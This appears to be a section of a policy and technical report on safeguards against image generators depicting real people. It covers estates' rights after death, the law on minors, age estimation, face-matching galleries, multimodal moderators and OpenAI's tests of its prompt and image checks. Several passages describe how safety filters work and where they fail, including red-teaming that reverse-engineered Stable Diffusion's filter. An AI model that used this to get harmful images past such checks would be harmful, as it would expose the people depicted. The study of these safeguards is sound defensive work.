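These terms depend on place as well as time, and a person's legal home can be hard to establish. Marilyn Monroe died at her home in Los Angeles in 1962, but her executors had maintained for tax purposes that her legal home was New York. In 2012 a federal appeals court held her successors to that claim. Since New York law gave her no right of publicity after death, they could not use California's. Britain has no general right of this kind to inherit. Relatives there may have to rely on copyright in a photograph or recording used to make the deepfake, as the London law firm Mishcon de Reya explains.

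### When the register is out of date

A *status change* occurs when a person moves from one legal or social category to another and the rule for depicting them changes as a result. Turning eighteen is another example, though its date is known from birth. For the dead, a company's rule has roughly this form:

permitted = f(person, date, place, requested scene).

To apply it, a company needs a *register* that records, along with each person's name, their date of death, legal home, heirs, any objection and the date the rights expire. The register has to be complete and current, and each entry has to be tied to the right jurisdiction.

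Dana Merrow, the invented singer from the earlier examples, lives in California and never consents to any use of her likeness. Under a rule like Sora's after the King dispute, a company blocks living people who have not consented, allows dead people unless their estates object, and honours an objection until the right of publicity expires.

| Date | Event | What the system should do | What happens if nobody updates the entry |
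|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1 March 2030 | She is alive | Block | The entry is still correct |
| 1 March 2030 | She dies | Allow | Over-blocking, because the register lists her as alive |
| 10 June 2031 | Her estate objects | Block | Leaks, because the register shows no objection |
| 1 March 2100 | The right expires | Allow | Over-blocking, because the old objection remains |

An outdated entry allows prohibited content if the rule has become stricter and blocks permitted content if the rule has become looser. The estate's objection is therefore the most urgent update for a company that mainly wants to avoid leaks. A false entry can be worse than a late one. If the company believes a hoax about Merrow's death in 2028, it removes protection from a living woman who never agreed to appear.

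The size of the problem depends on how quickly the company works. In a steady state,

outdated entries = changes per year × average delay in years.

If a register lists 10,000 living people, 1% of them die each year, and deaths take an average of three months to record, about 25 entries (0.25%) would be wrong at any time. These entries can affect a larger share of decisions because news of a celebrity's death prompts requests about that person. If those 25 people attracted 5% of all requests, the outdated entries would affect 20 times as many decisions as their share of the register suggests.

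A fixed waiting period makes late updates less harmful. If the company keeps blocking Merrow for two years after her death, it can record the death at any time before March 2032 without making an error. Her estate also gets time to organise itself. But users can't make tributes or satire when they most want to. The company has to choose a specific number of years, and publish it if it wants others to be able to check its work. If "recently deceased" is undefined, an outsider who finds a video of someone who died eighteen months ago can't tell whether it is a leak.

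Merrow's right would expire in 2070 in New York and in 2080 under the Danish draft. Under the NO FAKES bill, it would expire in 2040 unless her estate kept renewing it. A company with users everywhere could apply the longest term to everyone, but that would block many pictures that are legal where the user lives. Or it could keep separate rules for each jurisdiction and decide whether the singer's home or the viewer's location counts. The exemptions for satire and biography complicate every row of the table because they depend on the purpose of the video.

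Nobody keeps a register complete enough for this. California and New York both run public ones, and heirs generally can't recover damages for uses that took place before they registered. But these registers contain only people whose heirs filed a claim, and a filing doesn't prove that the claim is valid. Agencies hold other records. One of them, CMG Worldwide, has managed rights for more than 3,000 dead celebrities, according to NBC News' *Are deepfakes of dead historical figures rewriting the past?*

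Registers can also get lost when a product changes hands. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported in October 2026 that the model might return. According to 杨 (2026), in *消息称 OpenAI 计划“复活”Sora*, a summary on the Chinese site DoNews, OpenAI was negotiating to hand the model to a start-up that makes tools for film producers, but the two had not agreed on terms. If the start-up gets the model, it will presumably be able to use it to generate King's face. The estate's objection is recorded separately, so the start-up would also have to obtain that record and decide to honour it.

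### Estates, families and historians

One argument for giving heirs control is that the dead cannot respond to how they are depicted, while their relatives see the results. Sora users made videos of Malcolm X wrestling with King and telling crude jokes. His daughter Ilyasah Shabazz, who was two when gunmen killed him, called the videos deeply disrespectful and hurtful. Other users re-enacted the helicopter crash that killed the basketball player Kobe Bryant and his daughter. Grimmelmann argued that a studio couldn't simply revive the actor Christopher Lee for a new horror film, so it is hard to see why OpenAI could put him in thousands of short ones.

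The person who is hurt may not be the person who holds the rights. OpenAI accepts requests from authorised representatives and estate owners, so a daughter's public plea does not count unless she is one of them. Martin Luther King Jr.'s estate is a company that also sells licences, and in 2018 it allowed a truck manufacturer to use one of his sermons in a Super Bowl advertisement. When Ava DuVernay made *Selma*, a film about his campaign for voting rights, another studio already held the film rights to his speeches, so she wrote new ones in his style. That case involved copyright rather than likeness, but it shows that an owner's commercial arrangements can shape how a film tells history.

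Critics of the NO FAKES bill expect the same on a larger scale. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, describes the bill as another layer of internet censorship that misses the real privacy harms of AI replicas (Trendacosta, 2026, *Tell Congress*). NetChoice, a trade association of technology companies, told Roll Call that the bill would give platforms a financial incentive to remove lawful material. A rough calculation supports that worry. Platforms that make no good-faith effort to remove unauthorised replicas could owe up to $750,000 for each one. If a platform earned $10 from a doubtful video, it would be better off removing it whenever the chance of the full penalty exceeded 1 in 75,000. The good-faith defence should make the real incentive much weaker, and the bill exempts parody, news and documentaries. Still, leaks can bring large penalties, while over-blocking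 loses the platform only the video.

Much of the disagreement comes from treating several different wrongs as one. Distress to relatives fades as the people who knew the dead person die, which is a reason to limit protection to a term of years and explains why hardly anyone objects to a video of Henry VIII. The right of publicity was designed to prevent a second wrong, commercial exploitation. Deception is a third. NBC News used Sora to make realistic videos of President Eisenhower confessing to taking bribes and of President Kennedy, who died six years before the moon landing, announcing that it was fake. An heir's permission would not make either video less misleading, and the lie about Eisenhower may become easier to believe as fewer people remember him.

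A rule against deception would depend on whether viewers are likely to take a scene for real footage, as OpenAI's cartoon rule for elections does. It could allow a film or an obvious joke about any dead person, with or without an estate. OpenAI put visible watermarks on Sora's videos, but Sid Srinivasan, a computer scientist at Harvard, told NBC News that such marks are easy to remove. Such a rule would also do little to help Zelda Williams, who never suggested that anyone might mistake the videos of her father for real ones.

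Each approach applies only to the company that adopts it. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at the University of California, Berkeley, warned in the AFP story that when one platform sets limits, others may not.

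## Minors: legal age and apparent age

A company can enter a person's eighteenth birthday in its register years in advance, unlike the date of their death. But a picture may show that person looking much older or younger than they really are.

The word *minor* can refer to three separate facts. A real person's *legal age* follows from their date of birth. The *apparent age* is the age viewers would guess from the picture. The *stated age* is the one that a prompt, caption or story gives a character. These ordinary pictures show how the three can differ:

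| Picture | Legal age | Apparent age | Stated age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana Merrow, the invented singer, as a girl at a piano lesson | 45 | 7 | None |
| A graduation portrait of a young-looking teacher | 23 | 16 | None |
| A tall swimmer holding a medal | 16 | 25 | None |
| A cartoon elf baking bread | None | 10 | 300 |

Suppose a policy restricts pictures of minors. A check on dates of birth would allow pictures of adults who look like minors and block pictures of minors who look like adults, while a check on appearance would do the reverse. A fictional character such as an elf has no date of birth, and a check on stated age would allow it whenever the prompt gives an adult age. Users can type any number they like, so a stated adult age is weak evidence about what the picture will show.

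Image editing makes cases like the first row easy to produce. A user could upload Merrow's portrait to OpenAI's GPT-4o image generator and ask how Merrow looked at seven. OpenAI's block on photorealistic images of public figures who are minors, read literally, would not cover the result because Merrow is an adult.

### American law: appearance or a real child

The most exact legal definitions concern child sexual abuse material. They show how a rule can be based on one age or another, though they don't restrict ordinary pictures like those above. The U.S. Code's *Definitions for chapter* defines a minor as anyone under eighteen, but until 1984 the limit was sixteen.

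The Congressional Research Service's *Child Pornography* explains that in 1996 Congress extended the law to pictures of what appears to be a minor, even if no actual minor took part. This clause depended on apparent age. Another new clause covered material advertised or described in a way that "conveys the impression" that it showed a minor, which made it depend on something close to stated age.

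The Supreme Court struck down both clauses in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The Court had previously allowed bans on such material mainly because making it harms real children, and a picture made without a child records no such abuse. The 1996 wording could also have applied to serious films in which adults play teenagers. The government argued that realistic computer images would make it hard to prove that a real child was involved. The Court answered that the government may not ban lawful speech to suppress unlawful speech.

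In 2003 Congress replaced "appears to be" with "indistinguishable from". A picture meets this test if an ordinary viewer would conclude that it shows an actual minor. The test excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings. It still depends on apparent age, but the picture must also look real.

A different provision, which the 2002 case left alone, protects an *identifiable minor*, a person whom viewers can recognise as real by their face, likeness or another distinguishing feature. The person must have been under eighteen when the picture was created or altered, or an image of them as a minor must have been used to make it. Prosecutors don't have to prove who the person is.

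The second alternative can protect people who are now adults. If someone altered one of Merrow's childhood photographs, she could qualify at 45. It is less clear whether she would qualify if a generator made her adult face look younger. The model may have been trained on her childhood photographs, and the definition doesn't specify whether training counts as using an image to create a picture.

A separate statute covers obscene pictures of minors, including drawings and cartoons. *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Hall and Carpenter, 2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the statute can apply to a hand-drawn cartoon that shows no real person.

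That statute was also at issue in an August 2026 case about AI images. Prosecutors had charged Steven Anderegg of Wisconsin with producing, distributing and possessing realistic images made with the image generator Stable Diffusion. *United States of America v. Steven Anderegg* (Lee, 2026) sets out the earlier rulings that a federal appeals court had to reconcile. In 1969 the Supreme Court protected the possession of obscene material at home, but in 1990 it allowed a ban on possessing abuse images of actual children, even at home.

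The appeals court ruled for Anderegg on the possession charge. The lower court had already refused to dismiss the other charges. According to the child-protection group PACT's *Federal Appeals Court Holds that Home Possession of AI-Generated CSAM is Constitutionally*, the ruling protects home possession of AI-generated material that does not depict a particular child. Gullon-Scott (2026), in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive*, calls the ruling narrow by design and notes that Judge Lee invited the Supreme Court to revisit its precedents. The result in such a case depends on whether the picture shows a real child, which may not be clear from the picture alone.

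### The British test: the impression a picture gives

British law relies more on appearance. Under the Protection of Children Act 1978, a *pseudo-photograph* is an image that "appears to be a photograph", however it was made. The government factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that the definition covers AI images, and that making, possessing or distributing AI-generated abuse images is already illegal.

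The 1978 Act treats a pseudo-photograph as showing a child if that is the predominant impression it conveys, even if some physical features look adult. For a genuine photograph, a court considers all the evidence about the person's real age. The same adult face could therefore count as an adult's in a genuine photograph but as a child's in a generated one. A separate offence covers drawings and other images that don't look like photographs, including those of imaginary children.

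| Test | Deciding fact | Can a detector judge it from the picture alone? |
|---|---|---|
| US: identifiable minor | A recognisable real person's age when someone made the picture, or the use of their childhood image | No |
| US: indistinguishable from a real minor | Whether an ordinary viewer would take it for a real child | Largely |
| US, struck down in 2002: appears to be a minor | Apparent age | Largely |
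| US, struck down in 2002: conveys the impression | How someone advertised or described the material | No |
| UK: impression conveyed by a pseudo-photograph | Predominant apparent age | Largely |

A detector can learn to apply the tests marked "largely" from pictures that people have labelled by apparent age and realism. Its results will still differ from some viewers' judgments, and viewers also disagree with one another, particularly about faces that look close to eighteen.

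American law requires producers of sexually explicit films with real performers to examine each performer's identification and record their date of birth, so age isn't judged by appearance. This keeps a young-looking adult from being mistaken for a minor, but it cannot work for a face that a generator has invented.

### The first Stable Diffusion filter

Stable Diffusion's 2022 public release included an early output check that used apparent age. The developers did not document how the check worked, but in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked out its design in version 1.4 from the code.

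After the model generated a picture, CLIP's image encoder converted it into an embedding. The filter compared this embedding with those of 17 short texts, called sensitive concepts, and blacked out the picture if its similarity to any concept exceeded that concept's threshold.

Three further texts, the "special care" concepts, stood for depictions of children. If a picture was close to any of these, the filter lowered the thresholds for the 17 sensitive concepts. Write e for the picture's embedding, cᵢ for the embedding of sensitive concept i, and tᵢ for its threshold. The filter blocked the picture if, for some i from 1 to 17,

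cos(e, cᵢ) > tᵢ − m,

where cos is the cosine similarity. The reduction m was zero for most pictures and positive for any picture that matched a special-care concept. With an invented threshold of 0.20 and a reduction of 0.02, a picture that scored 0.19 would pass normally, but the filter would block it if it also appeared to show a child.

All 17 sensitive concepts concerned nudity or sexual content. A match with a special-care concept did not block an image by itself, so a picture of a child at a picnic would normally pass. The design did not require deciding firmly whether someone was a child. Moderate evidence of sexual content could be enough to block a picture if there was also evidence that it showed a child. Rando and colleagues considered the two-stage approach sensible but its implementation quite simplistic.

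The filter measured similarity to a phrase about children, not age in years, so no threshold corresponded to eighteen. The embeddings also carried irrelevant associations. When the researchers requested pictures of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the filter blocked 8 of 15, although the prompt was not sexually explicit. It blocked none when they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman".

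The developers had published the concepts only as embeddings, to spare users the explicit words, so people building products with Stable Diffusion could not easily tell what the filter covered. Rando and colleagues recovered 15 of the 17 sensitive concepts exactly and argued that developers should document such filters openly.

### What companies check now

More recent checks, such as Google's adults-only setting and OpenAI's classifier for uploaded photographs, sort people into children and adults. Like the American "indistinguishable" test, OpenAI's classifier depends on both realism and apparent age, so it should not label the cartoon elf a child.

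OpenAI's block on famous minors adds a rule based on legal age. A check that recognises names can protect the swimmer who looks 25 if she is well known, even though a classifier would label her an adult. If she is unknown, only a reliable record of her date of birth could protect her. OpenAI also runs extra evaluations for content involving minors.

### How accurately software estimates age

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an ongoing public evaluation of programs that estimate age from faces. In NIST's first test, in 2014, the best program came within five years of the true age for 67% of people. Its *mean absolute error*, the average gap between estimated and true age, was 4.3 years. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) found that the lowest error on the same kind of visa photographs had fallen to 3.1 years.

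An update in August 2025 gives results for people aged 18 to 24, the adults a program is most likely to mistake for minors. A program from Innovatrics had an average error of 2.0 years on police mugshots. Another developer's program had an error of 2.8 years on mugshots but 10.5 years on visa photographs. Sex, region of birth and image quality also affected accuracy, and no program was best in every respect. A company therefore needs to test a program on pictures like those its generator produces.

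Hanaoka and colleagues warn that average error is the wrong measure for deciding whether someone is old enough. A program that underestimates a teenager's age by a few years can have the same average error as one that overestimates it, but only the second lets a minor through.

NIST therefore also measures a test called *Challenge 25*, which accepts people without further proof of age only if they appear to be over 25, a margin of seven years. NIST calls the share of people aged 14 to 17 whom a program accepts the false positive rate, because its programs are meant to detect adults. For a safeguard meant to detect minors, this is the share of minors it misses. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest rate in the May 2026 update was 0.017, plus or minus 0.010, so even the best program accepted about one minor in 60.

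These tests use photographs of real people with known dates of birth. An invented face has only an apparent age. For a real person, the program's error has two parts:

estimate − legal age = (estimate − apparent age) + (apparent age − legal age).

If a policy depends on appearance, an age-estimation program makes a mistake only when it misjudges how old someone looks. If it estimates that a sixteen-year-old swimmer who looks 25 is 25, NIST would record an error of nine years, even though the program judged her appearance correctly. NIST's figures may therefore overstate the errors that matter under the British test, which is based on appearance. But generated faces may have unusual lighting, styles or proportions, which could make them harder to judge than official photographs.

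### What a safety margin costs

A company can reduce the number of missed minors by treating everyone who seems younger than some age T as a child. Suppose a generator produces 1,000 portraits, and viewers agree on the apparent age in each one: 100 people look 16, 200 look 21 and 700 look 30. The detector's errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of three years, which gives an average error of about 2.4 years. If Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, the chance of blocking someone who looks a years old is

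Pr(block) = Φ((T − a) / 3).

| Block if the estimate is below | Minors missed, of 100 | Adults who look 21 blocked, of 200 | Adults who look 30 blocked, of 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 25 | 32 | 0 |
| 21 | 5 | 100 | 1 |
| 25 | Fewer than 1 | 182 | 33 |

A three-year margin blocks 20 more pictures of minors but also wrongly blocks 69 more pictures of adults. Extending the margin to seven years blocks about five more pictures of minors and another 114 of adults, which is more than 20 for each additional picture of a minor. The seven-year margin also makes the service almost useless for adults who look 21.

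The real figures would probably be worse. This detector would miss about 0.1% of sixteen-year-olds at a threshold of 25, while the best program in NIST's test accepted 1.7% of minors aged 14 to 17. That program's errors may have a wider spread than three years, or large errors may be more common than a bell curve predicts. Doubling the margin would not necessarily remove rare mistakes such as those caused by poor lighting.

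How wide the margin should be depends on what the company is blocking. If it already refuses all sexual content, mistaking an adult for a child doesn't restrict that user any further. But if the rule prevents people from editing ordinary photographs of children, a wide margin also stops a 21-year-old from changing the background of her own graduation portrait. OpenAI accepted some mistakes of this kind when it chose to label borderline cases "child".

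### When a test would itself be a crime

Researchers can measure leaks of political deepfakes by generating pictures and counting them, but doing the same with child abuse images could itself be a crime. According to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025), developers who create and possess such material can be criminally liable under British law, even if they do so for safety testing. The American definitions contain no exception for testers. Anderegg still faced charges for producing and distributing the images.

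Public red-teaming evidence is therefore thin, and a lack of published failures doesn't show that a safeguard works. Testers can measure its parts on lawful pictures, for example by testing an age classifier on school portraits and a sexual-content classifier on pictures of adults. Suppose a check blocks a picture only when both classifiers flag it, and each would catch a known share of the forbidden pictures, r₁ and r₂. The recall of the whole check then satisfies

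r₁ + r₂ − 1 ≤ recall ≤ min(r₁, r₂).

If an age classifier detects 95% of minors and a second classifier detects 95% of sexual content, a filter that blocks pictures flagged by both catches between 90% and 95% of sexual pictures of minors. This holds only if the classifiers perform as well on these forbidden pictures as they did on lawful ones, which testers can't confirm without the forbidden pictures. A rule that refuses sexual content regardless of age is easier to test because it doesn't depend on the age classifier.

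In November 2025, the British government proposed an exemption for testing AI models. The amendments cover tests for child abuse images, extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent, as the Home Office minister Lord Hanson explains in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (2025). According to the government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, ministers would be able to authorise AI developers to run the tests, along with charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which finds and removes child abuse images online. The foundation's reports of AI-generated abuse material had risen from 199 to 426 in a year.

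The bill became law on 29 April 2026, as the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) notes, and the testing provision took effect two months later. Under the text of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the provision allows a minister to make regulations that give approved testers a defence, but doesn't itself authorise anyone. Those regulations can set conditions, charge fees, allow the minister to suspend an approval, and create offences for testers who break the conditions. By early December 2026, ministers did not appear to have published any regulations or named a tester, so companies still had no defence to rely on.

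The Act also creates an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool intended for creating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The offence was not yet in force in August. The government says the offence targets people who adapt models for this purpose and will not criminalise AI developers. The testing defence can extend to this offence, which would let approved testers examine adapted models that offenders share. The testing provision does not require them to publish the results.

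## Detectors that examine the finished picture

An output check runs after the generator has drawn the picture, so it works the same way whether the user typed a singer's name, misspelt it or only described her. It can also catch a real face that nobody requested, like the pop stars that early DALL·E 3 sometimes drew for vague prompts. There are two main kinds of output check. A *face matcher* compares the faces in the picture with photographs of protected people. A *multimodal moderator*, a model that takes in both text and images, compares the whole picture with a written policy.

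### How face matching works

A face matcher finds each face in the picture, moves it to a standard position, and passes it through a neural network that produces a face embedding. In ArcFace, a widely used system, the embedding has 512 numbers, as *AI-Powered Facial Mask Removal Is Not Suitable For Identification* (2026) explains. The program then compares two embeddings u and v by their *cosine similarity*,

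s(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher for faces that look more alike.

The protected people's reference photographs form a *gallery*. One photograph may show an unusual pose or expression, so it helps to combine several of each person, as *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (2026) does to measure how well generators keep a person's face. If aⱼ is the combined embedding for the j-th person in the gallery, the check flags a generated face v when

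maxⱼ s(v, aⱼ) ≥ τ.

The threshold τ determines how alike two faces must be to count as a match. With a higher threshold, a detector flags fewer strangers but misses more pictures of the protected person. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a talk on NIST's tests, describes the threshold as a way for the system's owner to carry out a policy. For ArcFace, *Peepers & Pixels* (2025) used a threshold of 0.356, at which about one in 10,000 comparisons between different people gives a false match.

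Suppose Dana Merrow, the invented singer, is in a gallery with this threshold. A generated face that scores 0.62 against her reference triggers the check, and one that scores 0.34 does not. A tester would find the check's recall by generating many pictures of her and calculating the share that reach the threshold. The average score can be above the threshold even when the check misses many pictures. If five pictures score 0.70 and five score 0.10, the average is 0.40, which is above the threshold, but the check catches only half of them.

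Face matching also needs a reasonably clear view. In a small test in *Peepers & Pixels*, ArcFace classified at least 95% of face pairs correctly when the eyes were 10 or more pixels apart. At 5 pixels, it missed 81% of pairs showing the same person and wrongly matched 66% of pairs showing different people. People did better than the software at that size. Some viewers could therefore recognise a politician in the back row of a generated crowd whom the check misses.

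Viewers also use cues that a face matcher is supposed to ignore. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reports that people relied heavily on hairstyle and sometimes rejected a genuine photograph because the person's hairstyle had changed. A picture with Merrow's famous haircut and a slightly wrong face might convince her fans but score below the threshold.

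### A gallery is still a list

A gallery solves several problems of name lists. Whether a user misspells Merrow's name, gives her stage name or describes her, the detector checks the picture for the same face. Dana Merrow the dentist can have her own portrait, because her face doesn't match the singer's. If a user asks for "John Smith", the detector flags the picture only if it resembles somebody in the gallery.

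But a gallery protects only the people in it. The town planning director who was on no name list would be missing from most galleries too, so a fake picture of the director taking a bribe would pass. Someone still has to decide whom to include, obtain photographs, and record which rules apply to each person.

YouTube runs a gallery of this kind, although it checks uploaded videos rather than the output of a generator. Only adults can enrol, and they must submit an identity document and a short video of their face. YouTube scans each newly uploaded video once for the faces of enrolled people. When it finds a match, the person can review the video and ask for its removal. YouTube considers whether the video is parody or satire before it decides.

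YouTube first offered its likeness detection tool to members of its Partner Program in 2025. It announced a pilot for officials, journalists and political candidates in *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists*, and Axios' *YouTube expands deepfake detection tool to politicians and journalists* (2026) reported the pilot in March. The tool later became available to all adult creators, according to PPC Land's *YouTube's AI face shield now covers every creator 18 and over*. Each extension let more people enrol, whether or not the software had become better at recognising faces.

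YouTube warns that the tool may flag genuine footage of an enrolled person, such as a clip from their own channel. The person reviews each match before anything happens, so a mistake takes a moment of their attention. If a generator blocked every match automatically, the same mistake would cause over-blocking.

YouTube stores an enrolled person's data for at most three years after they last signed in. Someone who dies would therefore presumably drop out of the gallery within three years, even if their family wanted the protection to continue.

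### False matches as the gallery grows

A false match rate of one in 10,000 sounds low, but the check compares every generated face with every person in the gallery. If each comparison with a stranger has a probability p of a false match, and the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one false match in a gallery of N people is

Pr(false match) = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021) therefore treats this error as a function of gallery size and threshold. The table applies the formula to pictures of people who are not in the gallery.

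| People in the gallery | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 63.2% | 1.0% |
| 100,000 | More than 99.9% | 9.5% |

A threshold that suits a gallery of 100 people would block most innocent portraits if the gallery grew to 10,000. The company can raise the threshold as it adds people, but then it misses more pictures of the people it already protects. A better matcher misses fewer of them. Grother put his own 2004 portrait into a gallery with 12 million other people, and modern programs found it from many other photographs of him, including some in shadow or at steep angles. Those were real photographs, though, and a generated likeness may be less exact.

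Even a false match rate of one in a million comparisons causes many errors in a popular product. If users generate 10 million faces a day and none belong to people in the 10,000-person gallery, the check would wrongly flag about 100,000 of them.

Argueta and colleagues used ArcFace to compare police photographs of eight men with three galleries of different sizes and find the most similar other person in each. The average similarity of that person was 0.181 among 500 photographs, 0.249 among 5,000, and 0.406 among about 24,000. Only the last exceeds the threshold of 0.356. This fits the formula, which gives a 91% chance of at least one false match among 24,000 strangers at a false match rate of one in 10,000. But eight men are a small sample, and the largest gallery came from a later version of the photograph collection, which may explain part of the rise.

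False matches are more common for some groups than for others. Grother tested one program at a threshold that nominally gives one false match in about 33,000 comparisons. For pairs of men aged 20 to 35, the actual rate was about one in 24,000 when both came from Poland and one in 1,550 when both came from Ghana. At those rates, if each generated face were compared with a gallery of 1,000 men of the same age and origin, 4% of the Polish faces and 48% of the Ghanaian faces would falsely match someone. Real galleries are more mixed, which lowers both figures. Still, using a single threshold for everyone could make a generator much less useful for some groups of users than for others.

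### Lookalikes

Some false matches come from people who really do look alike. *Benchmarking Human Face Similarity Using Identical Twins* (2022) measured similarity with a neural network. Of 15,455 people in a collection without twins, 39.8% had at least one possible lookalike who resembled them as closely as identical twins resemble each other on average. At a much stricter threshold, the figure was 1.5%. *Reliable Detection of Doppelgängers based on Deep Face Representations* (Rathgeb, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) found that pairs of lookalikes get very high similarity scores and significantly raise the false match rate.

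Lookalikes cause a similar problem for a gallery as namesakes do for a name list. If Merrow has a twin sister who works as a model, the sister might be unable to generate pictures of herself, because her uploaded photograph would match the singer's reference.

Rathgeb and colleagues trained another program to distinguish lookalikes from true matches. When set so that both error rates were equal, it mistook about 2.7% of lookalikes for true matches and about 2.7% of true matches for lookalikes. Such a program would help with uploaded photographs, because a photograph shows a particular person. A generated face may not. If it resembles both Merrow and an unknown woman, nothing in the picture makes it a picture of one rather than the other.

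A likeness depends on whom viewers recognise, so some of a detector's apparent false matches may be correct. Argueta and colleagues had 104 students study a man's face and then look for him among six photographs. When he was absent, the students picked the lookalike 8% of the time if the lookalike came from the smallest gallery, 9% for the middle one and 20% for the largest. A picture that one viewer in five mistakes for a senator could do some of the harm of a true portrait. A policy would have to state how many viewers must make that mistake for the picture to count as a likeness.

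### The law on biometric data

To build a gallery, a company has to store measurements of people's faces, which many laws treat as sensitive. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation prohibits processing biometric data to identify someone unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before collecting a scan of someone's facial geometry, and lets people sue over violations.

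Consent is easy to obtain from people who enrol themselves, but relying on self-enrolment limits the gallery to people who know about it and trust the company. To protect every senator by default, a company would have to store the faces of senators who had never agreed, or find another legal basis for storing them. The people who most want to keep their faces out of AI systems may also be the least willing to submit a reference video.

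The software also has to process faces that are not in the gallery, because it must compute an embedding for a face before it can tell whether the face matches. YouTube's scans include bystanders and children. Its legal basis for processing faces is consent for people who enrol and "legitimate interests" for everyone else, and it discards the data on faces that do not match. The same question of legal basis would arise for an image generator whenever a user uploaded a group photograph.

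### Models that read the policy

A multimodal moderator checks the finished picture against the text of a policy, without needing a gallery of reference images. It can consider the scene as well as the person, so a policy can allow a picture of a senator at a podium and forbid one of the same senator in a fabricated arrest. When the policy changes, the company can rewrite the text instead of training a new classifier.

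That works only if the model applies the policy it receives rather than a general sense of what is unsafe. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 265 pictures and 28 policies. Nearly every picture was acceptable under some policies and forbidden under others. For example, a medical platform might permit nudity that a family service would block.

They scored the models by *F1*, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged pictures that really break the policy:

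F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A second measure, the policy-shift score, gives credit only when a model correctly changes its answer for the same picture. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Moderator | Average F1 | Policy-shift score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.0 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B, trained for this task | 76.9 | 72.1 |
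| People | 90.1 | Not reported |

A single score is not enough to judge a detector. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never changed its answer correctly when the policy changed. A model that flags nearly everything would get a similar result, because its recall would be high and about half the cases are forbidden.

The specially trained model did best overall, but its F1 fell from 86.8 on policies like those in its training to 67.0 on new ones, where Gemini scored 74.2. It took about 0.16 seconds per picture, against 6 seconds for Gemini, which matters to a company that checks every picture before showing it. Song and colleagues chose pictures near the boundaries of the policies, so these scores probably understate performance on ordinary pictures. Newer models may also do better.

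The benchmark does not test whether a moderator recognises who is in a picture. To produce the correct answers, Song and colleagues had three models record visible facts about each picture, such as whether it showed a weapon or a medical setting, and then applied a fixed rule to turn those facts into a decision. For a policy on likeness, the facts would have to include that the picture shows Dana Merrow and that she did not consent. A model might identify her from the picture, but it could not tell from the picture that she had not consented.

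### OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0

OpenAI's monitor, a multimodal moderator, can be compared with the prompt check using the April 2026 test of ChatGPT Images 2.0. OpenAI had the automated grader judge each picture ten times and used the consensus to decide whether the picture broke the rules. The table shows what each check would have caught in the standard mode and in the slower "thinking" mode.

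| | Standard mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden pictures | 685 | 464 |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by both | 469 (68.5%) | 173 (37.3%) |
| Caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |

The image check caught more than the prompt check in both modes, and the difference was much larger in thinking mode. In that mode the model turns many forbidden requests into harmless pictures, so the forbidden pictures that remain probably come from less obvious requests, which are harder to catch from the words alone.

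Two checks complement each other best when they miss different pictures. If their errors were independent, and the checks had recalls r₁ and r₂, the two together would catch

1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂).

This gives 97.1% in standard mode and 88.0% in thinking mode, slightly more than the actual 96.1% and 87.5%. In standard mode, independent checks would have missed about 20 pictures instead of 27, a difference at the edge of what chance could explain. In thinking mode, they would have missed about 56 instead of 58, a difference chance could easily explain.

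The errors of the prompt check and the image check were close to independent. In standard mode, when the prompt check missed a request, the image check still caught the resulting picture 83% of the time, compared with 89% when the prompt check caught the request. In thinking mode the figures were 76% and 78%. This is good evidence that an output check removes most of the dependence on wording, since phrasing that gets a request past the prompt check does little to get the picture past the image check.

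The prompt check is still worth keeping. With the image check alone, 87 forbidden pictures would have reached users in standard mode instead of 27, and 107 in thinking mode instead of 58.

The test pooled every category of forbidden picture, so it doesn't measure how well the image check recognises particular people. A check could do very well on gore and nudity and still miss most politicians.

The test could miss such a weakness, because it counts a picture as forbidden only if the grader flags it. Suppose the system draws 100 forbidden pictures of a little-known official, and the grader recognises her in 40 (these figures are invented). If the image check catches 36 of those 40 and none of the other 60, the test would report a recall of 90%, while the true figure is 36%. The risk is greatest if the grader and the check are similar models that fail to recognise many of the same faces.

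The evaluation also gives no false-positive rate. OpenAI counted a permitted picture as a safe outcome whether or not a check would have blocked it, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

### "A man in a suit"

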